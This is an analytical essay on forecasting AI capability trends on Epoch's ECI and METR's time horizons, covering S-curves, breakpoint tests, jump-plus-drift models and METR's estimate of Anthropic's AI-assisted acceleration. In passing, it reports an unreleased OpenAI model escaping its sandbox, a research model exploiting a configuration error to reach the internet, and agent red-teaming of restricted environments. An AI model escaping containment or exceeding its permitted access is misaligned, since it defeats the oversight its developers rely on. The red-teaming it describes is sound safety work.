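Base ability comes from a model's size, data and ordinary training. The reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. Each follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues date the inflection point to 21 November 2024 for base ability and to 6 June 2026 for reasoning, four months after they wrote. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then falls below it.

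They also prove a theorem about a simplified version in which k S-curves of equal steepness multiply together and take off one after another. Before the first inflection, the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Each time a component levels off, the growth rate falls by about one, and after the last inflection growth stops. Several S-curves can therefore look like a single exponential for a long time. But in this version the percentage growth rate can only fall, while METR's doubling time has shortened from seven months to about four. The fitted model avoids this limit because its reasoning term can start late and speed growth up again.

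Epoch's data cast doubt on the idea that base ability was levelling off in late 2024. In its separate series for models without reasoning, the record score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That is a rate of 11 points a year, much faster than in the year after GPT-4. The series ends there because Epoch counts every later model as a reasoning model.

No model set a record in the summer of 2026, which seemed to fit the predicted slowdown after June, but scores had risen again by November. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 ECI points and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July, 162. In Epoch's November newsletter, Fable 5.2 was 4 to 6 points above Astra after allowing for rounding. Adding the two differences, each taken within its own edition, gives a rise of 8 to 10 points between July and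 November, or about two doublings. The two-part model allows little more than one doubling after June. This evidence favours continued growth, but it is weaker than the evidence against the simple curve, because the conversion from ECI points to doublings is imprecise for individual models and METR's older suite cannot measure horizons this long.

Ge and colleagues present their model as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and their main conclusion is that progress will level off without new breakthroughs. Nobody can test this without agreeing beforehand on what a breakthrough is, because if scores keep rising, a defender can always say that one must have happened. To make the hypothesis testable, one would have to name the methods available today, estimate how far they can go, and treat any further progress without a new method as evidence against it.

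### Whether "linear" describes the ability or the index

A more basic objection is that capability has no natural unit. A thermometer's degrees are equally spaced because physics provides an independent account of temperature, and no comparable account exists for AI capability. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the difference depends on the scale used.

The same progress can look steady on one scale and accelerate sharply on another, even when both scales rank the models in the same order. On the ECI, the improvement from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 is 0.6 times the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. When the scores are converted to time horizons at 4.7 points per doubling, the later improvement is nearly six times the earlier one.

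The ECI has this problem too, even though it combines many benchmarks. Its formula assumes that scores on every test follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and steepness. A different curve could fit about as well and would stretch some parts of the scale more than others. Benchmark designers also try to make tests that separate the current leading models. If newer tests pick up finer differences, or concentrate on the mathematics and coding at which reasoning models excel, part of the acceleration in 2024 could come from the tests. METR's measure might not be an independent check, because it too combines sets of short and long tasks that may behave differently.

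The best reply is that a forecast doesn't need a natural unit. Epoch AI uses curves fitted to real results to convert each ECI value back into an expected score on each benchmark. A forecast that the frontier will rise by 14 ECI points is therefore a forecast of benchmark scores, which can be checked whatever the true scale of capability is.

The objection that the scale is arbitrary is also weaker against jumps than against long-run trends. Any smooth stretching of the scale affects neighbouring steps in much the same way. The step to o1-mini was 5.5 times the one before it, and the step to o1 was three times the one after it. To make both look ordinary, a new scale would have to compress the region between 130 and 143 and leave the spacing on either side unchanged. That could happen if the tests changed at exactly that point, but it is a much more specific claim than the general objection.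 Comparing a pace of 3 points a year in 2023 with one of 13 in 2026 is less reliable, because it requires the scale to stay even across more than 30 points.

The reply does not justify treating the index as a measure of general ability. Lee also reports separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra led the overall index by 2 points. So whether the frontier rose that month depends on how much weight the index gives each subject.

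Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The ECI could rise in a straight line while the number of jobs AI can do changes little at first, then a great deal once models pass that standard.

### Progress that the public line misses

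Companies can have better models than the public has seen, as METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed. If the best internal score at time t is I(t) and the delay before release is L, the public score is

P(t) = I(t − L).

A constant delay moves the public line to the right without changing its slope. At 14 points a year, a three-month delay puts the public line 3.5 points below the internal one. A changing delay changes the slope to 14 × (1 − the change in L per year), where L is the delay in years. If companies took two months to release a model in January and five months by December, the public line would rise at 10.5 points a year while internal progress stayed at 14. If the delay shrank from five months to two, the public line would rise at 17.5 points a year.

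Delayed releases can also create jumps. A company that gains 14 points a year internally can produce a 5-point jump by waiting a little over four months between releases, provided no rival releases something in between. A rival usually will release something in that time if several companies are close together.

The public frontier did not move between 9 June and 1 September 2026. Inside OpenAI, however, an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company responded by pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. Public records alone would therefore not have shown that OpenAI had a newer model during the lull, or that training had run into trouble before Astra set its record in September.

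OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause covered reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

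The pause isn't visible in the release calendar. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, both during the pause. Those models were already finished, so any slowdown would have affected later releases, and even there it would have been hard to detect. At 14 points a year, 11 days of lost progress is 0.4 points, and a month is 1.2.

Cancelling a release has a larger effect. Playtech.ro's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared less than two months after OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. It came out on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If OpenAI had released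 GPT-6.1 Astra, the public would probably have seen two smaller improvements. The cancellation made progress in OpenAI's own series more uneven, but it hardly did so at the frontier, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra.

Small differences in timing can decide whether a jump occurred, even when the models and their scores are the same. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November, one day after Fable 5.2, whereas Hindustan Times describes Carbon as already out. If Carbon came out after Fable 5.2, Fable 5.2's step must be measured from Astra instead, which could make it a jump.

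Companies also release some models only to selected customers. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass a verification programme and, through its Claude Security product, to Claude Enterprise customers. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox during testing. In fields like these, the best public models may fall steadily further behind what the companies can do, and the ECI trend could still stay straight.

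Forecasters should therefore decide whether they mean the public frontier or the internal one. The public frontier is the right one for predicting what customers will be able to use next year. The internal frontier matters more for predicting how fast AI will speed up research inside the companies, or what might escape from a training run, but outsiders see it only when a company or an evaluator publishes something about it.

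## Telling a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace

When a new model scores well above the trend, a forecaster has to judge how progress will continue. It may continue at its old pace from the higher level (a level shift). It may stall until the old trend line reaches that level, because the jump only brought forward progress that was coming anyway (a pull-forward). Or the pace may have risen, with the jump as the first sign (a new slope).

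Suppose the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year and a new model scores 6 points above the trend line. The table shows how far the frontier would be above the trend line's value on the day of the jump. In the last row, the pace has doubled.

| | Day of the jump | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-forward | 6 | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| Level shift | 6 | 9.5 | 13 | 20 |
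| New slope | 6 | 13 | 20 | 34 |

A one-off jump and a lasting change of pace look the same on the day of the jump. After three months, the scores expected under each are 3.5 points apart, which is about the uncertainty in a single score. After six months the difference is 6 or 7 points, so the forecaster needs to wait to tell them apart, but not for a whole year.

A new method usually produces a one-off jump, because each company can adopt it only once. Later models keep using the method and rivals copy it, so the next releases should reach the new level fairly soon and then improve at the old pace.

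An unusually large training run is more likely to produce a pull-forward than a lasting change of pace. If a 2.5-fold increase in computing power adds 14 points, a company could score 6 points above the trend by using about 1.5 times the trend's computing power. Its next model would fall back towards the trend line unless that model also used more computing power than the trend.

A lasting change of pace needs a cause that keeps acting. One possible cause is feedback from AI-assisted research, in which each model helps build the next. Its effect should appear slowly, because a model has to exist before anyone can use it to develop a successor, and then it should continue. A new method can also change the pace if companies can scale it up year after year.

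### Looking for a breakpoint

A breakpoint test checks whether a trend that changes at some date describes the scores much better than a single straight line. It works like this:

1. Fit one straight line to all the scores and add up the squared errors. Call the total S.
2. Pick a date τ and fit a line that may change there: y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ) + d × (1 from τ onward, 0 before). Here b is the old slope, c is the change in slope and d is the size of the jump. Setting c to zero gives a pure level shift, and setting d to zero gives a bend with no jump.
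3. Repeat for other dates and keep the one with the smallest S.
4. Check that the improvement is worth the extra freedom, since a line that may change always fits at least as well as one that may not. A common yardstick is the Bayesian information criterion, BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln n, where n is the number of scores and k the number of values the fit had to choose. Lower is better.

With the break fixed at o1-mini's release on 12 September 2024, the 18 records in Epoch's September table give these results:

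| Fit | Squared errors (S) | BIC | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 167 | 46 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Level shift only | 133 | 45 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| New slope only | 91 | 38 | 7.4 | 16.7 |
| Both | 19 | 13 | 2.3 | 14.2 |

The fit that includes both a jump and a change of pace is the best by a wide margin. In that fit, the jump is 8 points and the later pace is six times the earlier one. But that ratio depends heavily on whether the fit includes a jump. Without one, the pace only a little more than doubles, because the bend in the line has to account for part of the jump.

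The break date matters just as much. If it is free to vary, a bend with no jump lowers S to 31 and the BIC to 21. The break then falls no later than February 2024, more than six months before the first reasoning model came out. That fit is still worse than the one with both a jump and a bend, but only five records come before o1-mini, and one of them is a year away from the rest.

A pull-forward is harder to see in a series of record scores, because a record cannot fall. It would appear as a long wait for the next record. At the 2023 and early 2024 pace of 3 points a year, the record would not have reached o1's score until autumn 2028, yet Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat that score in 104 days. The reasoning models therefore did not simply bring forward gains from the next few years.

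### Scoring the curves on later data

A curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) scored eight curves on data not used to fit them. The simplest was a straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The other six were a line with at most one breakpoint, a line with a slight logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a pair of separate lines for models with and without reasoning.

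Epoch tried each curve on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores that followed. It then added the later models one at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again after each. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the next six months. It repeated the comparison with the data prepared in four ways. One of these spreads each gain over the days between records, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress.

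On three of the four measures, the two separate lines did best. Reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. That is much less than the sixfold increase in the September table, and the starting point probably explains much of the difference. Epoch included GPT-3.5, so GPT-4's large step made the early line steeper.

Epoch cautions that several curves that keep getting steeper predicted about as well, so the study can't determine the growth rate or rule out further acceleration. The pair of lines that predicted best also relies on someone having already labelled the models, which shows where the break is. Forecasters rarely have that information, and nobody could have drawn the second line in June 2024.

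The measures are also less independent than they look, because all three that sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and companies can train on them directly. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise finds that METR's horizon and the ECI have both risen about twice as fast since early 2024, and it suggests that METR's choice of coding tasks may be responsible. Some of the time horizon's acceleration in 2024 may also come from its scale, because the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI.

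WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting companies have not trained for much. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change of pace.

### How soon a test notices

Ho and colleagues used simulations to examine how long a forecaster would have to wait to detect an acceleration. They simulated models whose capabilities suddenly began to improve faster at a known time, and generated their scores on made-up benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty. From the scores alone, they estimated the models' capabilities and fitted a line with one breakpoint to the frontier. They counted the acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes on either side of the breakpoint exceeded a set threshold.

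With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was also 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did, so a change at one company is harder to spot than a change across the industry.

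Two or three months is surprisingly quick, given that even a full year of scores gives a poor estimate of the pace, but the method also raises many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, the method detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. A slope based on a few new models varies widely, so it often crosses the threshold by chance.

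Even if the method caught every real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds that a doubling had occurred by only 1/0.38 ≈ 2.6. That would raise a forecaster's estimate from 10% to 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which then need to be checked against other evidence.

On the real data available in 2025, the test put a breakpoint in April 2024, with a pace 1.95 times as fast afterward. This was the largest speedup in the series, but it fell just short of the twofold threshold for counting as an acceleration.

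### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the general public. Its score came from Anthropic's own version of the index, often called AECI, which uses internal benchmarks as well as public ones and is therefore not comparable with Epoch's scores. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's models had followed a straight line until then. The company calculated the change of pace with the break at two different models:

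| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

So the same model implied either a near doubling or a fourfold increase. The fourfold figure depends on the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Over so short a time, an error of one point in either score changes the slope by 6 points a year.

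The blog Forecasting AI Futures calculated that if the time horizon doubled every month from then on, by the end of 2026 AI would handle tasks that take a person more than five working years. It called this unlikely and suggested that Mythos Preview was an outlier. Up to November, the time horizon of the best public models actually doubled about every three months.

Anthropic announced its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview. The company fitted a line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, which rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above, within the usual error.

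At first sight this looks like a pull-forward, with the next release giving back the gain. But Opus 4.7 belongs to a smaller class of model. It suggests that the gain came with Mythos Preview's size, or with something that Anthropic had not yet applied to its smaller models. It is poor evidence on whether AI-assisted research had changed the pace, because nine days is far too short for one model to help build another. (Anthropic's staff probably had Mythos Preview earlier than that, though not by enough to matter much.)

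Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time, but kept the details confidential. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suspected that the gains came from a larger or better initial training run, which he guessed used about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. That would be roughly in line with Epoch's long-run trend for the industry, but it may have been above trend for Anthropic. If it was above Anthropic's trend, the company's later models should move back towards the earlier capability trend as its training runs return to their usual growth.

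Feedback was at least possible. Anthropic's technical staff reported in an informal poll that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would have been without AI. How much faster that makes the research as a whole is disputed, since researchers also need computing power for experiments. A simple way to express the disagreement is

speed-up in progress = (gain in productivity)^e.

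Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by a factor of 1.75, which implies an e of about 0.40. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace would take a gain of about fortyfold, roughly ten times what it had observed, which implies an e of 0.19. At that value, a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3.

Some evidence also suggests that nothing unusual had happened. Forecasting AI Futures reports that Ramez Naam used Claude Opus to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result. The blog hadn't verified the conversion, and the converted score for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, did not match the public one. Epoch's September table is a more reliable check on the frontier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which took the public record two months after Mythos Preview, was only about half a point above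 the straight line through the reasoning models.

The table is less reassuring about Anthropic alone, whose best public score rose quickly from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, at a rate of 22 points a year. The frontier still stayed on trend because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached nearly the same level as Fable 5.

The two indices may also measure different things. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index includes more coding and tool use, while scores at the top of Epoch's depend mainly on mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding and tool use are the skills most likely to speed up AI research.

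### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment based on far better data than outsiders normally have. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's records of computing power, headcount and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

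The main finding, as thezvi quotes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's scores on its own index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the newer trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, and dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15. METR also considered the interviews and internal data, and its broader judgment is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

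METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guesses about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research, though METR calls that figure substantially uncertain. If the figure were right, using AI in research would account for about 11 of the 14 extra points a year. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

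The staff polls only loosely support METR's estimate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. With the two values of e above, a twelvefold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.6 or 2.7. METR's estimate lies between these figures, but so would almost any plausible estimate, and METR itself treats the polls as very weak evidence.

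The central estimate varies a good deal with METR's analytical choices. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives, and a ratio of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says that ratio may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

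The baseline is another weak point. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace were 18 points a year instead of 15, the recent pace would be only 1.6 times as fast as normal. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement. However, automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

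Outsiders cannot settle these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a reply quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. METR's team did not fully agree among themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

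The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters in practice because a doubling of the pace counts as a "dramatic acceleration" under Anthropic's safety policy. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, and METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, no benchmark trend can show whether the true figure is above or below 2.

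### Whether a single jump explains it

Mythos Preview came out almost exactly halfway between October 2025 and October 2026, so a forecaster should ask how much of METR's ratio that one model could produce. Suppose Anthropic's pace had stayed at 15 points a year throughout, apart from a permanent jump of 5.8 points in April. With scores spread evenly over the year, a straight line fitted to that year alone would rise by

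15 + 1.5 × 5.8 ≈ 24 points a year,

or 1.6 times the old pace. (If the line had to start where the old trend ended, the ratio would be 1.4.) A one-off jump could therefore produce a ratio inside METR's interval with no lasting change of pace. To reach 1.9 in this way, the jump would have to be about 9 points.

We can tell a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace by looking at the scores of the models that came after Mythos Preview. Between April and October, Anthropic's scores would have risen by another 7.5 points at the old pace, or by 14.5 at 29 points a year.

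thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a step at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. But METR also had scores for three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October, and he argues that a single step can't explain the results once those are included. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. If those models had returned to the old pace, adding them should have lowered the estimate.

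dprkay, who had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways, prefers a mixture: a substantial jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If the earlier slope was 15, that means about 24 points a year. This version fits the data quite well, and he accepts that METR's evidence counts against a jump with no change in slope. He is guessing that the last of the unreleased models belongs to the larger Mythos class, though, and his own trend lines leave out the mid-sized Sonnet models. With so few points, dropping one class of model can change the answer.

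The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) accepts the new slope but disputes its cause, responding to METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, by looking at each company separately. The frontier's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled, a change visible in Epoch's public scores. Each company has therefore sped up once. If AI agents caused the second acceleration, nostalgebraist asks, why does it look so much like the first, which happened before agents were good enough to help? Perhaps large-scale training for reasoning reached Anthropic later.

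Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The catch-up explanation therefore works only if large-scale training came well after the method. That is possible, and it is consistent with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic caught up on a known method, its new pace should last as long as the method keeps scaling, but there is no reason to expect the pace to rise further. If AI-assisted research is the cause, the pace should keep rising, and other companies with similar tools should speed up too.

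### What to check in the months after a jump

| Check, three to six months later | Pull-forward | Level shift | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next record | About as long as the old line takes to catch up | Close to the usual gap | Short, or followed by an unusually large step |
| Rivals | Take months to match the jump | Match it, then continue at the old pace | Also speed up, if they have access to the same cause |
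| The company's smaller models | Stay on the old line | Move above it by a fixed amount | Move further above it with each release |
| Slope without the model that jumped | Old slope | Old slope on each side of the jump | Steeper |
| The suspected cause | Has returned to normal | Is now standard practice | Is still growing |

A forecaster should also check whether the conclusion holds with the breakpoint one model earlier or later, and on a second measure. If the conclusion depends on a single date or measure, it is too early to change the forecast much.

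Mythos Preview's six-month window ended in October 2026. If the model had only pulled progress forward, its 5.8-point lead would have lasted until September, and later models would have lowered the estimated slope. The unreleased models raised the estimate instead, so a pure pull-forward is the least likely of the three explanations. The jump could still be a level shift with some increase in slope, or a full doubling of the pace.

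The companies' public scores suggest a smaller or more local change. In the November edition of the index, Anthropic's best score rose at a rate of 23 points a year between Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's rose at 17 to 18 points a year between December 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both rates are imprecise, but Anthropic was probably improving faster. nostalgebraist would expect this, but it is also compatible with AI-assisted research if Anthropic has used it more effectively.

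The evidence for an acceleration is weaker on real work. Naam looks at the length of research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time inside the company, and finds that it grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. So a new slope on the index may apply mostly to tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check.

Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, too recently to run the same checks on it. OpenAI matched its score within eight days, so an exceptional training run at Anthropic alone is unlikely to explain it. How far the score was above trend depends on which earlier model the trend line starts from. Extending 14 points a year from OpenAI's December 2025 model gives 170 on the day Fable 5.2 was released, 3.6 points below its actual score. Starting from Gemini 3 Pro, which came out three weeks before the OpenAI model,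 gives 167, almost 7 points below.

With the smaller lead, the frontier on 9 May 2027 would be at about 177 after a pull-forward, 180 after a level shift and 187 if the pace had doubled, all on the November edition's scale. Because the scores have errors of about 3 points, only the doubling would be clearly distinguishable. The wait for the next clear record could help tell the other two apart. After a pull-forward, no model should beat Fable 5.2 until about the middle of February, which is roughly twice the usual wait. But a pause in training or a cancelled release could cause the same delay, so a winter without a new record would not by itself show that the jump was a pull-forward.

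## Combining rare jumps with frequent small updates

Nobody will know until well into 2027 whether Fable 5.2 was a one-off, but some people need a forecast for next year before then. Their forecast has to include the steady gains, the chance of another jump and the chance that the pace has changed. They also need a rule for how much to revise it when the next model comes out.

### Drift, noise and jumps

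A simple model adds up the parts:

gain in one year = μ + ε + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N.

Here μ is the drift in points a year. The noise, ε, averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. It covers measurement error, the luck of release dates and uncertainty about the drift itself. N is the number of jumps in the year, which arrive independently at an average rate of λ, and each J is the size of one jump. If the parts are independent of one another,

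mean = μ + λE[J]

variance = σ² + λE[J²],

where E[J] is the average size of a jump and E[J²] is the average of the squared sizes. Squaring gives rare, large jumps a big effect on the variance. One 20-point jump a decade and two 1-point jumps a year both add 2 points to the mean, but the first adds 40 to the variance and the second adds only 2.

Take the twelve months from 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set its record of 162.5. The drift since o1 had been 13.4 points a year. The ECI's two jumps give a rate of 0.58 a year, an average size of 6.3 points and an average squared size of 40. A σ of 3 points is a reasonable guess: it combines a scatter of 1.5 points at each end of the year with an error of 2 points a year in the drift. Then

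mean = 13.4 + 0.58 × 6.3 ≈ 17.1 points

variance = 3² + 0.58 × 40 ≈ 32,

which is a standard deviation of 5.7 points. (The rate uses the table to 1 September. Stopping the clock on 9 June would raise the mean by about 0.3.) Epoch's own trend of 14 points a year would be the wrong drift to use, because Epoch's line starts at o1-mini and already contains o1's jump.

The drift is estimated from the period since o1 (December 2024) and the jump rate from the period since GPT-4 (March 2023). Combining them assumes that the faster drift will last and that jumps are as likely as they used to be. Estimating both from the longer period would give the average pace since GPT-4, 11.2 points a year, which now looks too slow, and the shorter period contains no jumps. In the two years to June 2026, which contained both jumps, the frontier rose at 16.5 points a year, so a mean of 17 is slightly above its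 pace in its best two years.

The threshold matters less here than it did for the chance of a jump. If a 3-point gain counts as a jump, GPT-5.5 Pro's step moves from the drift to the jumps. The drift then falls to 11.3 points a year, the jumps add 4.6, and the mean is 15.9 instead of 17.1.

### The mean, the median and the tail

The next table compares three versions of the forecast. The last averages over possible jump rates, using the Jeffreys prior. All three assume normally distributed noise and jumps of 6.3 points.

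| Gain over twelve months | Drift only | Jumps at a known rate | Jumps at an uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 13.4 | 16.2 | 16.6 |
| Mean | 13.4 | 17.1 | 17.9 |
| 95th percentile | 18.3 | 27.6 | 30.8 |
| Chance of 20 points or more | 1% | 27% | 31% |

A year without a jump is still the most likely outcome, at 56%, and would bring a gain of around 13 points. The median is higher because some years have a jump, and the mean is higher still because a few have two or three. Leaving out jumps lowers the central forecast by 3 or 4 points, but its largest effect is on the tail, where it makes a 20-point gain in one year look almost impossible.

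The right number depends on the decision. A bettor offered even odds on whether the gain will exceed some figure needs the median. A planner whose costs rise in proportion to capability needs the mean, since over many years the total cost depends on the average. A safety team has to finish its safeguards before the model they are meant for exists, so it should plan for something like the 95th percentile, about 190 on the index by June 2027, even though the median is below 179.

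The planner also has to choose the right scale. If the time horizon doubles with every 4.7 ECI points, the median forecast implies that it will grow about 11-fold in the year, while the mean multiple is about 19. Because a jump multiplies the horizon, the few years with unusually large gains raise the mean horizon much more than they raise the mean ECI.

Forecasts of dates have their long tail on the late side. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. It defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a range of dates for its arrival in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Lifland's 10th percentile was June 2027, his median was January 2030, and his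 90th percentile was October 2070. Someone who read only the median would think they had more than three years to prepare, although Lifland saw a one-in-ten chance that they had less than a year.

### Checking the forecast

The worked forecast will not resolve until June 2027, but the November edition of the index allows a rough check. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a model page from that edition, lists GPT-5 Pro at 151 points, which was the record on 9 November 2025. Exactly a year later, Fable 5.2 raised the record to 173, a gain of about 22 points. The forecasting model gives an 18% chance of a gain that large, so the result is high but not surprising. Part of the gain comes from ending the year on the day of a new record. Measured one day earlier, it was about 19 points.

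This is a weak test, because seven of those twelve months had already passed by June and helped to set the drift. The rise after June has to be estimated by linking editions through GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 1.4 points below Fable 5 in the September table. The frontier in November was 8 to 10 points above Sol, so it had risen by roughly 7 to 9 points in five months. The model's mean for that period is 7.1 points, and drift alone would have given 5.6. Each score has an error of about 3 points, so the result is consistent with both the model and drift alone.

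A forecaster should state the forecast as a gain over a named model and take both scores from the edition that is current when the forecast resolves. Refits raised Fable 5's score by about 1.5 points between June and September, so a forecast of "179.5 by June 2027" would have become easier to meet without any new model.

### What one release should change

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the pace has doubled to 26.8 points a year, and an 80% chance that it is still 13.4. A new record then arrives after the usual gap of 49 days. The expected rise over that gap is 1.8 points at the old pace and 3.6 at the doubled pace. The difference between two consecutive scores has an error of perhaps 2 points.

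If the new record is on trend, 1.8 points above the last, the likelihood ratio in favour of the old pace is

e^(1.8² / (2 × 2²)) ≈ 1.5.

The chance of a doubled pace falls only from 20% to 14%, and the expected drift only from 16.1 to 15.3 points a year.

On-trend releases mostly make the forecaster more certain about the drift. If the forecaster's estimate of the drift starts with an error of 2 points a year, one such release reduces the error to 1.98, and a full year of them reduces it to about 1.4.

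Suppose instead that the new record is 7 points above the last one. At the old pace, noise would rarely produce so large a gain, and a jump has only a 7.5% chance of occurring in any 49-day period, so the forecaster has to compare unlikely explanations.

| Explanation | Before the release | After a 7-point record |
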